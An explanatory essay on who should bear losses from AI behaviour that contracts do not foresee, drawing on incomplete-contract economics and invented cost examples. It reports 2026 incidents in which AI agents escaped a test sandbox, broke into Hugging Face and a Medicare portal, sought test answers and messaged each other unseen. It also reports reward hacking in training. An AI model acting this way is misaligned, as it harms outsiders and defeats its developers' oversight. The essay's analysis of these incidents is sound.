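# Allocating responsibility for AI behaviour that contracts cannot anticipate

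## The parties, their contracts and behaviour no one wrote down

Companies buy AI systems under contracts that set a price, limit how the buyer may use the system and assign responsibility for certain losses. The systems sometimes do things that no clause mentions. Contract law, tort law (the rules on harm between people, whether or not they have an agreement) and economics all address who should bear the resulting losses. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not specify what each party must do in every circumstance that may arise, and nearly all contracts are incomplete in this sense. AI systems widen the gaps because their abilities can change after the parties have signed.

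An AI system often involves several parties. The *developer* trains a model and supplies it to others. The *deployer* builds that model into a product or service and offers it to users. The *user* is the person or firm that uses the deployed system, such as a shop that has software order its stock. The deployer has one contract with the developer and another with the user, but the developer and user often have no contract with each other. A company can fill more than one role. OpenAI develops the GPT models and sells access to firms that build on them, but it is also a deployer because it runs ChatGPT for the public.

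Beyond this chain stands the *outsider*, someone whom the system harms and who has no contract with the developer, the deployer or the user.

### What the contracts can settle

Price is the simplest contract term, followed by permitted use. For example, a developer may forbid the deployer from offering the model for medical diagnosis, and the deployer will then usually pass the ban on to its customers.

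A *warranty* is a promise that something about the product is true or will stay true, for example that the service will perform as its documentation describes. If the promise is broken, the buyer can claim compensation. An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to cover losses or claims that fall on another. For example, a developer might promise to pay if a publisher sues the deployer over text the model produced. A *liability cap* is a limit on what one party can owe the other under the contract. It is often set at a year's fees, which ties the seller's maximum loss to its earnings from the deal, whatever the size of the harm.

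An indemnity has to be read together with the liability cap, because even a generous indemnity is worth no more than the cap that applies to it. Buyers' lawyers therefore often ask to exclude the indemnity from the cap.

### Contract, tort and the outsider

Liability in contract depends on what a party promised to do and whether the party did it. In English and American law, it usually doesn't matter whether the party was careless. A seller who promised a certain result and failed to deliver it is in breach, however hard the seller tried. The court usually awards the buyer enough money to put it in the position it would have been in had the seller kept the promise.

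Tort duties come from the law itself, and people owe them even to strangers. A driver owes care to a pedestrian without any contract between them. Negligence, the most common tort, depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether the lack of it caused the harm. For some activities, the law imposes liability even without carelessness. Tort damages are meant to return the injured person to their position before the harm.

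A contract between two companies can decide which of them ends up paying, but it cannot take away an outsider's rights. Suppose a court orders a deployer to pay an outsider $300,000, and the developer has promised the deployer an indemnity capped at $100,000. The deployer collects $100,000 from the developer and bears the other $200,000. The indemnity does not change the outsider's $300,000 claim against the deployer. If the outsider sues the developer directly, the developer cannot rely on the cap, because the outsider never agreed to it.

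An outsider who has the right to sue may still lose. They have to show who was careless and how that caused the loss, which is hard to do from outside the companies. Courts in many common-law countries are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where no person was injured and no property damaged. How far statutes and rulings on AI make such claims easier varies by country.

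### Two break-ins of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI are examples of behaviour no one wrote down. Both involved *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task by taking actions themselves, such as running code or operating a website.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers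 and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first statement.

People inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before July. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet in tests that allowed neither. On 27 June, Sabin writes, a monitoring tool flagged the same activity, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July after an outage, closed some of the holes and let the tests resume. The people in charge of that response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own models were behind it until 20 July, a day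 after an alert prompted an investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. By the time the two security teams spoke, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the damage.

The other incident happened earlier but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending in response to a request. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server,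 and that the company found no evidence the agent had reached patient records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said a taskforce would look into whether the agent's entry had broken Australian law.

The Australian government complained mostly about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next day, twelve weeks after the breach. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*,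 2026).

A supply contract would normally specify a contact for such a notice and a deadline in days. An outsider has no such clause to invoke. Even a good clause would have covered only part of the delay, because a duty to report has little effect until somebody notices the event, and OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to notice this one. The breach was already on file for the remaining four weeks or more. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has since opened a review, whose *Terms of Reference* cover AI firms' duty to notify and whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" are sufficient.

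In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, as Sabin notes.

The two incidents provide limited evidence about contracts. In each, OpenAI was running its own model for its own purposes, so there was no deployer or user with whom to dispute who should pay. Hugging Face and Services Australia were in roughly the position of the outsider, because they had agreed to no terms for the work the agents were doing. We therefore need an invented case to work out what a dispute along the whole chain would look like.

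### Why terms for AI are harder to write

A buyer of conventional software can list the functions it wants, test the version that arrives and accept or reject it. The program then stays the same until somebody installs another version. A deployer that uses a model over the internet is in a weaker position, because the developer can alter or replace the model during the contract while the deployer's product keeps sending requests to the same place. Tests the deployer ran before a change may not show how the new model behaves. Some developers let customers stay on an older version, but usually only for a limited time.

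An update can also introduce behaviour that nobody designed. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that the agents had tried more and more often to search for hidden files and probe the limits of their tools. Training had reinforced this behaviour because some of these attempts earned a reward. No engineer had specified it, so it would not have appeared on any feature list a developer might attach to a contract.

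The developer does not have a full list of what a finished model can do when it signs a contract, so the deployer cannot have one either. The developer finds out by experiment, as in the test behind the Hugging Face break-in. That test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for help elsewhere, and along the way they found and used a flaw in a commercial software product that its maker did not yet know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended, can lead to outcomes "that developers may not have anticipated".

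Some of this behaviour can be foreseen. A team at OpenAI had seen the warning signs in May, and the company admits that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Since the summer of 2026, anyone who drafts a contract for an agent knows that the agent may get past an access restriction, but still cannot know whose restriction it will be, how the agent will get past it or how much harm will result. However, both incidents involved models running with fewer safeguards than the products OpenAI sells, so they probably overstate what an ordinary deployer would encounter.

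The last difficulty is that agents can harm third parties directly. A system that only returns text can mislead its user, but others come to harm only if the user acts on the text. The agent in Australia had an ordinary research task, and when one public body refused it, it moved on to the next without asking anybody. Even a contract that lists the systems an agent may touch cannot list in advance everyone the agent might harm if it goes beyond them.

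### The ordering-agent case

The following case is invented, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It serves to compare different ways of dividing the cost.

A developer licenses a model to a deployer for $1 million a year, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The deployer builds an agent on the model, and a retailer uses the agent to order stock. During the contract, the developer updates the model, which lets the agent operate external websites unaided. Neither the developer's contract with the deployer nor the deployer's contract with the retailer mentions this ability. The agent gets past an access restriction at a wholesaler and corrupts the wholesaler's orders, which costs the wholesaler $4 million. The wholesaler has no contract with any of the other three companies.

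Either company could have taken a *precaution*, meaning a costly step that makes harm less likely or smaller. The developer could have spent $100,000 testing the updated model for such behaviour, and the deployer could have spent $50,000 restricting the agent's permissions. Each step reduces the risk on its own, and the risk is lowest if both companies act.

| Precautions taken | Cost to the developer | Cost to the deployer | Yearly chance of the $4 million loss |
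|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 10% |
| Developer tests | $100,000 | $0 | 6% |
| Deployer restricts permissions | $0 | $50,000 | 5% |
| Both | $100,000 | $50,000 | 2% |

Companies and courts have three approaches to a case like this. In *specification in advance*, the parties write into the contract at signing which behaviour is required, which is forbidden, and who pays for departures. In *renegotiation*, they agree to change the terms after signing, when new facts appear, such as an update that lets the agent operate outside websites. Under *default rules*, they leave the matter open and accept the rules that the law applies when a contract does not cover an issue. The parties may usually change these rules.

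## Why contracts are incomplete, and whether it matters

In the ordering-agent case, neither contract mentions that the agent might later operate outside websites. This omission could have any of several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

### Four reasons for a missing term

A contract may omit an event because nobody thought of it. Before 2026 few lawyers would have drafted a clause about agents that leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents did during its tests. Economists attribute such gaps to *bounded rationality*, the limits on what people can foresee and work out. A longer list of forbidden acts doesn't help, because nobody can list an act they haven't imagined. The parties can only agree in general terms who will decide, or who will pay, when something unforeseen happens.

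The parties may also have thought of the event but found it too expensive to describe. A retailer does not want its agent to order unreasonable quantities, but what counts as unreasonable depends on the product, the season, the price and the shelf life. The parties could write a limit for every combination, but usually they will write "reasonable" and let a court decide later what it meant for the disputed order. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a model by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry that explains why even billion-dollar contracts contain such words. The drafter has to distinguish each new grade of performance from all the others, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of grades, while each extra grade improves only a narrow range of decisions. Even a tiny drafting cost then makes a somewhat vague contract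 the best one. Cheaper drafting would narrow this kind of gap, and Rinehart thinks language models could in theory provide it.

Other events are easy to describe but hard to prove. A contract might make the developer pay if the model was at fault and the deployer pay if its instructions were. After an accident, the engineers on both sides may know which it was. Economists call a fact *observable* if the parties know it and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to a court. Better drafting can't make a fact verifiable. The parties need better evidence, for example from logs or an outside inspector, or they can tie payment to something they can prove. Rinehart doubts that logs, model weights or a model's own explanations would meet legal standards of proof. This is probably too pessimistic about logs, since courts routinely accept computer records. The doubt is more reasonable for weights,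 the numbers that make up a trained model, because they rarely show a judge why the model acted as it did.

The fourth possibility is that one party knew about the problem and kept silent. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the updated model sometimes gets past login pages. The developer may say nothing because proposing a clause about this would alert the deployer, who would then ask for a lower price or a larger indemnity. The remedy is a duty to disclose test results, or a rule that puts the better-informed party at a disadvantage if it stays silent (a *penalty default*). A duty to disclose doesn't help if the developer didn't know either.

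In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) doubt that private knowledge alone can explain why a contract lacks a term. Private knowledge normally only distorts the term. For example, an insurer that cannot tell safe customers from risky ones still offers the safe ones some cover, but less of it. To explain why a term would be left out altogether, the economist Kathryn Spier also had to assume a fixed cost of writing or enforcing each clause.

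Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also point to gaps that none of these reasons explains well. Few contracts in 2020 had a pandemic clause, although a pandemic is easy to describe and verify, and they know of no rush to add one since. They suggest that parties sometimes leave out a foreseeable event on purpose, because the terms for one event become a reference point when the parties bargain over another. Suppose a contract sets an extra fee of $50,000 if an update lets the agent browse the web and $200,000 if it lets the agent make payments. The update instead lets the agent negotiate with suppliers. The deployer will point to the lower fee and the developer to the higher one, and whoever loses the argument may then perform grudgingly. With neither fee in the contract, they might have split the gain with little dispute.

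### From Simon to Hart and Moore

Rinehart traces this line of research to Herbert Simon, who in 1951 modelled employment as an incomplete contract. The worker accepts a wage, and the employer decides later what the work will be. From the 1970s Oliver Williamson stressed that trading partners become locked in. A buyer may have many possible suppliers before signing, but once both sides have invested in the deal, leaving is costly. Each side can then exploit the other's sunk investment to extract better terms, which is called *hold-up*. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that this makes ownership important, because the owner of an asset decides what the contract leaves open.

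Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how far the parties could fill the gaps in a contract by including a procedure for revising its terms. They found severe limits, because the parties can always rescind the contract and negotiate a new one.

Klein (2013) notes in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that the approach of Grossman, Hart and Moore assumed contracts are incomplete but had no explicit theory of why, and that critics such as Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole saw this as a major weakness.

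### Maskin and Tirole's challenge

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, accept that parties often cannot describe the future and ask whether it matters. In the end the parties care only about their payoffs, so perhaps they can write the contract on payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The argument runs as follows:

1. At signing, the parties cannot describe what will happen or what they will then want to do.
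2. They can still attach probabilities to what the future will be worth to each of them.
3. When the time comes, both of them see what has happened and what each possible action is worth to either side. A court can at least check whether a given action is possible.
4. They can bind themselves not to renegotiate.
5. Payoffs capture everything that should affect the outcome, so two situations with the same payoffs call for the same division of the gains.
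6. Therefore parties who can describe nothing in advance do as well as parties who can describe everything.

The assumption about probabilities is the awkward one for the earlier literature because the standard models already rely on it. In those models, each party decides how much to invest by weighing the cost against the expected return. Maskin and Tirole argue that anyone who can do that knows enough to contract on payoffs.

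Their simplest example applies easily to AI. A deployer expects to need one new function in the model next year, worth $300,000 to it, but nobody can yet say which. The contract lets the developer name a function then. The deployer either accepts and pays just under $300,000, or refuses and pays nothing. Every other function is worthless to the deployer, so the developer earns money only by naming the right one. The deployer gets its share of the gain through a lower licence fee at signing.

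That works because both sides know the value in advance. If they don't, the contract has to give them a reason to report it truthfully later. Maskin and Tirole use a procedure of announcements, challenges and fines, building on earlier work by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer and costs nothing to make. The buyer announces the value and pays that amount. If the buyer announces 10, the seller may challenge. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

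| After the buyer announces 10 | True value 14 | True value 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from accepting at 6, leaving aside the fine | 8 | 4 |
| Buyer's gain from refusing, leaving aside the fine | 7 | 5 |
| Seller's result from a challenge | 15 | −4 |
| Seller's result without a challenge | 10 | 10 |

A buyer who lied will accept the offer, so the seller gains by challenging. The buyer then loses 1, but would have lost nothing by telling the truth. A buyer who told the truth will refuse the offer, so the seller does not challenge, and in neither case does a court have to find out what the good is worth.

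### Renegotiation, complexity and small errors

Maskin and Tirole do not propose that companies sign such contracts. They agree that drafting costs and renegotiation matter in practice, and conclude that economists need a better theory of bounded rationality. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin calls the literature's results on ownership valuable and disputes only some of its foundations.

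Most of the rebuttal concerned the promise not to renegotiate. In the example of the unnamed function, the deployer could refuse the right function at $300,000 and then offer $150,000 for it. The developer has already built the function and would rather accept than lose the sale. A developer that expects this will put less work into the function. Fines paid to third parties are just as unreliable, since both sides would rather split the money than hand it over.

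Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) to critics who said the theory lacked a rigorous basis, with a model meant to supply one. Ilya Segal published a related model the same year. In both, the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, and they could trade many different goods, only one of which will turn out to be right. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract becomes hardly better than no contract, so the parties may as well wait and bargain later. An AI model that can take on thousands of different tasks looks more like this setting than like one with only a few possible goods.

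Maskin and Tirole had already proposed a clause under which either party collects a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract. Each party would then have a reason to reveal any secret deal. They also showed that if the parties are even slightly risk-averse, fines of random size can keep the procedure working despite renegotiation. These are good answers within the theory, but Maskin and Tirole concede that most private contracts do not prohibit renegotiation.

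Aghion and colleagues attacked the assumption that both sides see the true value. Suppose each receives a signal that is almost always right, and the buyer's is the more accurate. A buyer whose signal indicates 14 announces 10. If buyers normally tell the truth, the seller infers that the buyer's signal was low, trusts that signal over their own and doesn't challenge. The buyer therefore gains by lying, so truth-telling breaks down however small the errors are. More generally, for the kinds of outcome that contract theorists usually want to secure, every staged procedure of this sort can fail under some arbitrarily small error.

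The scope of that result is open to dispute. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, points out that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors that fit this pattern. But in a laboratory test reported in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017), the procedure failed to elicit the truth in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew the value exactly.

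### A clause about losses

The part of Maskin and Tirole's argument that is useful for AI liability is much simpler than their procedure. A contract can make the developer pay for any loss the system causes without describing the behaviour that causes it. Such a clause covers both an agent that corrupts a wholesaler's orders and one that does something nobody has yet imagined.

The objections to the announcement procedure apply only weakly to such a clause. The wholesaler can prove much of its loss from its own books, so fines aren't needed to make the parties reveal the figure. Renegotiation is also less of a threat, because once the harm has happened, the payment only moves money from one company to the other, and the two would gain little from dropping the clause beyond the saved legal fees.

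Failing to foresee details can still make a contract worse, as Maskin and Tirole illustrate with coloured widgets. A seller who works hard produces a blue widget, and one who shirks produces a red one. Hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it, and the buyer doesn't care about colour. If the parties could foresee the colours, the buyer could reward hard work by paying for blue. Since they cannot, the payment has to depend on quality, and a hard-working seller with bad luck earns less. A developer is in the same position if nobody can say at signing what traces careful testing will leave in a future model. A developer whose contract makes it pay for losses will sometimes pay even when it was careful.

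Someone must also prove that the system caused the loss. Even OpenAI, which had all the records of its own tests, was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its models. In the ordering-agent case, the developer could argue that the deployer gave the agent too many permissions, or that the retailer set it an impossible target. It is fairly easy to prove the cost of repairing the wholesaler's orders, but much harder to prove the value of the customers it lost in the meantime.

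A more basic difficulty is that both companies need to take care, but the clause gives only one of them a reason to. If both take precautions, the expected loss is $80,000 a year and the precautions cost $150,000. That total of $230,000 is the lowest of the four combinations. But under the clause the deployer never pays for harm, so it does not spend the $50,000 needed to restrict permissions. The developer does test, because $100,000 of testing cuts its expected payments from $400,000 to $240,000. The total is then $340,000, which is $110,000 more than necessary.

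Splitting the loss does not solve this. If the deployer has restricted permissions, testing costs the developer $100,000 and prevents a further $120,000 in expected losses, so the developer will test only if it bears at least 83% of any loss. If the developer tests, restricting permissions costs the deployer $50,000 and prevents $160,000 in expected losses, so the deployer will restrict them only if it bears at least 31%. These minimum shares add up to more than 100%, so no split gives both parties enough incentive to act.

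The parties can avoid this problem by specifying one precaution in the contract. If the contract requires the deployer to restrict the agent's permissions, which a court can check, and leaves the entire loss with the developer, both have reason to take care. The developer must also be able to pay for the loss. If it had only $1 million to lose and the deployer took no precautions, testing would save it only $40,000 a year, so it would not spend $100,000 on testing.

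### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, find the same kind of gap between an AI system and its designers. Designers often train a system with a *reward function*, a formula that scores what the system does. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game, wanting it to race well but rewarding it only for the points it earned. The system learned to score highly by circling around targets on the course without finishing the race.

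Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete have counterparts in the design of AI rewards. Designers fail to think of every situation, or decide that covering more of them is not worth the engineering effort. They cannot yet turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from, much as parties cannot contract on a fact that no court can verify. They may also release a system with a rough reward and plan to revise it, as companies sign a short contract and expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that better engineering alone will not eliminate them.

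The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for work that is easy to measure draws their effort away from work that is not. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. This lesson from contract theory applies directly to AI. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but not courtesy towards other drivers, so they may do better to weaken the reward for speed than to perfect it.

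People cope with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and shared norms supply terms that the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, she could lose her job or her reputation, and she would feel guilty. These unwritten terms also change with circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will blame her for breaking the vase.

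From this they conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a similar connection to outside norms. The system would have to learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count that against taking them. They don't suggest that designers build in one community's values, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

Designing a reward function differs from contracting with a worker in several ways, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out. A designer and a machine do not bargain over it, so neither obviously corresponds to a contracting party who withholds information. A worker has her own interests, whereas a machine gets its goal from the designer, although their goals can still conflict if the reward differs from what the designer wanted. The most important difference for liability is that a worker fears damages and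 dismissal, which are hard to apply to a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see more promise in a built-in equivalent of guilt. Until that works reliably, fines and damages have to target the companies, which can change how they train and deploy the system.

The break-ins of 2026 also present a different problem from the vase example, in which the robot doesn't know that vases matter. The agent that hacked the Medicare portal ran on a model that could very probably have explained, if asked, why breaking into a health agency's server is wrong. The agent knew the norm, in some sense, but gave it too little weight.

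*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) makes the same comparison with contracts but proposes a narrower source for the missing terms. Nay would train AI systems on law, including statutes, court opinions and the way lawyers apply broad standards, such as a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, to new facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also include informal norms, whose content they leave open. Nay prefers law because legislatures have endorsed it and courts can settle what it means, but admits that it partly reflects who has held political power. Law may be easier to learn from, but many of the norms that keep the worker away from the vase have never been written into a statute.

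## Who decides what the contract leaves open

A clause that settles who pays for losses from unforeseen behaviour still leaves open who decides what happens next, for example whether the developer may install an update that lets the ordering agent use outside websites. Economists call the right to make decisions that a contract leaves open a *residual control right*.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book sells well and the contract does not cover a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to use an asset in any way that the owner has not signed away and the law does not forbid.

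A *specified right* is one the contract names, such as the publisher's right to the copies it ordered. A power plant could likewise buy the right to choose which part of a neighbouring mine its coal comes from. But many other decisions about the mine might matter in other circumstances, and listing them all could cost more than buying the mine. Liability is separate from both kinds of right because it concerns only who pays for a loss, so a party can have either control or liability without the other.

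### How control affects investment

Grossman and Hart consider two firms that sign a contract and then each invest in the relationship, in ways that no court can check. Later the circumstances become clear, and the firms bargain over the decisions that the contract left open. Both know all the facts by then, so they always agree on the best decision. They differ only over how to divide the gain, which the model splits equally. Each firm therefore receives what it would have had if the talks had failed (its fallback), plus half of what the agreement adds:

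payoff = own fallback + ½ × (joint value with agreement − sum of both fallbacks)

Control matters because it determines what each company gets if negotiations fail. Suppose a deployer can spend $60,000 tuning its product to one version of a model. The tuning adds $100,000 to its earnings if that version stays in service, and keeping the version running costs the developer nothing. If the developer may retire the version at will, the deployer gets nothing from the tuning unless the two reach a deal, so the developer can demand half of the $100,000 for keeping the version. The deployer would then spend $60,000 to receive $50,000, so it doesn't tune the product, and the two companies together miss out on a net gain of $40,000. If the deployer has the right to keep the version running, it makes the investment because it will earn the full $100,000.

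Giving the deployer control also has a drawback, because it weakens the developer's bargaining position. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a mine manager whose mine now belongs to the power plant it supplies. The new owner can veto her ideas for running the mine more cheaply or demand part of the gain, so she has less reason to look for them. In Grossman and Hart's model, the party that gains control tends to invest too much and the party that loses it too little. If each keeps control of its own assets, both typically invest a moderate but insufficient amount. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose investment matters most, and that the parties should divide it if both investments are important.

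"The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" applies its theory to insurance, where either the insurer or the sales agent may own the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can take the clients to another insurer. Property and casualty policies come up for renewal often, and renewal depends partly on the agent's service. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for these policies, but only about 12% of life insurance premiums, where clients switch less. The pattern fits the theory, although the economist Howard Marvel had explained part of it differently, as a way for insurers to protect their spending on advertising.

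The theory applies only to investments that the parties cannot write into the contract. If the deployer could prove how well it had tuned its product, the developer could promise to pay for the work. Hart also points out that buying an asset brings little control if the person who runs it is irreplaceable. A deployer with its own copy of a model would gain less if the developer's engineers were the only people who could keep it working.

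### Updates, logs, shut-offs and permitted uses

Developers that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep most of the residual control. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, for example, customers receive rights to use the services only "as explicitly granted".

The developer normally decides when to update a model. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI could update its services periodically and had to notify the customer only if an update materially reduced what the services could do. The customer then had five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. The clause would not have helped the deployer in the ordering-agent case, because that update added an ability.

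The developer also decides when to retire a model. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own schedules, so the company that operates the service can hold this right even if another company trained the model.

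In most cases, the developer should probably decide when to retire a model. Its spending on a new model matters to all its customers, while one deployer's tuning matters mainly to that deployer. If every deployer could keep its chosen version indefinitely, the developer would have to run them all. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. But thousands of deployers each make investments that a retirement can destroy, and a notice period protects only part of those investments. *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* (Walter, 2026), a lawyer's advice to companies buying AI, recommends asking for specified rights: notice of material changes, continued use of the old version for a transition period, export of data and settings, and a way out of the contract if a change seriously affects the business.

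Logs usually stay with whoever runs the system that produces them. In the ordering-agent case, the developer would have records of the requests to its model, the deployer would have records of the agent's actions, and the wholesaler would have records of what reached its own site. None of these alone would show the whole chain of events. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, administrators at a company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to see logs of how its staff use the product. The right to decide how long to keep a log deserves its own clause, because a company that deletes its records early may destroy the evidence against it. A contract can let each company keep its own logs but require it to preserve them after an incident and share them with the other party.

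Several parties can hold the right to shut an agent off, since any one of them can stop the harm. The user can end the task, the deployer can withdraw the agent's permissions, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Anthropic's terms, as reproduced in the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, allow it to suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or that the customer is breaking its rules on use. It makes sense to limit the permitted grounds, because a developer with complete discretion could threaten to suspend a dependent customer to raise the price. But a risk to the developer's own services does not obviously include a risk to a wholesaler, so a contract for agents should also mention harm to outsiders.

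The developer can often change the permitted uses during the contract too. Anthropic, for example, emails customers when it updates its Usage Policy. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 contains new provisions on weapons development and a verification programme for cybersecurity research, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. A developer needs to be able to ban a newly discovered dangerous use without waiting for every deployer to agree. That reason doesn't apply to commercial restrictions, such as a ban on products that compete with the developer's own, so a deployer could reasonably insist that these stay fixed until renewal.

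### Should liability follow control?

It seems natural that whoever controls a decision should pay for its consequences, since that gives them a reason to decide well. Contracts can depart from this in harmful ways. Under Anthropic's *Commercial terms*, the customer "is responsible for all activity under its account". If a court read such a clause broadly, the deployer in the ordering-agent case would bear losses from an update it neither chose nor tested.

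The rule is harder to apply when control is divided, as in the ordering-agent case, where the developer controls testing and the deployer controls permissions. It works better when applied to each decision separately. For instance, the deployer could pay for losses caused by ignoring an agreed limit on permissions.

There can be good reasons to separate control from liability even for a single decision. Suppose the developer sees a warning that the ordering agent is about to bypass an access restriction. There is a 10% chance that the warning is correct and the agent will cause a $4 million loss. Stopping the agent would cost the deployer $200,000 in lost business. The expected harm is $400,000, so the developer should stop the agent. But suppose the developer has to compensate the deployer for the interruption, while its liability for the harm is capped at $1 million. Letting the agent run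 then costs the developer an expected $100,000 and stopping it costs $200,000, so the developer lets it run.

Freeing the developer from liability for the interruption corrects this. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's terms do so by making customers bear the losses from a suspension. But the developer may then stop agents too readily. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected loss is $40,000, of which the developer would bear $10,000. It would still prefer to stop the agent, even though that costs the deployer $200,000. Excusing the developer only if it had reasonable grounds for stopping the agent would reduce this problem.

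Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find a similar conflict when a user lets an agent operate the user's account on a platform. If the platform may exclude agents at will, it can wait until the user and the agent's provider have invested in automation and then demand a share of the benefits. Expecting this, the user and provider invest too little. Giving the user the right to admit any agent reduces this danger, but some of the security and privacy harms then fall on the platform and others, so the provider spends too little on safety.

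Zhang and Xu propose making control conditional. An agent that meets verifiable requirements, such as clear authorisation from the user and records that others can audit, would have protected access, while the platform could still refuse other agents. In their simulations, this does better than giving either side full control. Because the simulations use assumed values, they illustrate the argument but do not measure the benefit. The proposal also would not protect an agent that gets past an access restriction, like the one at the wholesaler.

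Making liability depend on control can also encourage companies to give up control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says US law on employers' liability for their workers applies to AI agents "where control shown", and advises companies to retain and document their control. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might instead build no remote shut-off. To prevent this, the law or the contract can also make a company liable for failing to keep a control that a careful company would have kept.

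### Who invests when the price comes later

Both the deployer's tuning and the user's automation are vulnerable to hold-up. A small game shows how different contracts deal with it. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The product is worth nothing to anyone else. The seller could be a developer that adapts a model to one deployer's business, with the figures in thousands of dollars. Adapting is worthwhile because it produces a net gain of 4. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the product, but no court can verify it.

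Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt the product. A seller who has adapted it has already spent 8 on it and has no other customer, so it accepts an offer of 1 and ends up with −7. A seller who hasn't adapted it accepts the same offer and ends up with 1, so the seller does not adapt the product.

Fixing the price at 15 does not help. The seller receives 15 whether or not it adapts the product, so it will not spend 8 on adapting it. The buyer foresees paying 15 for something worth 10 and refuses to sign.

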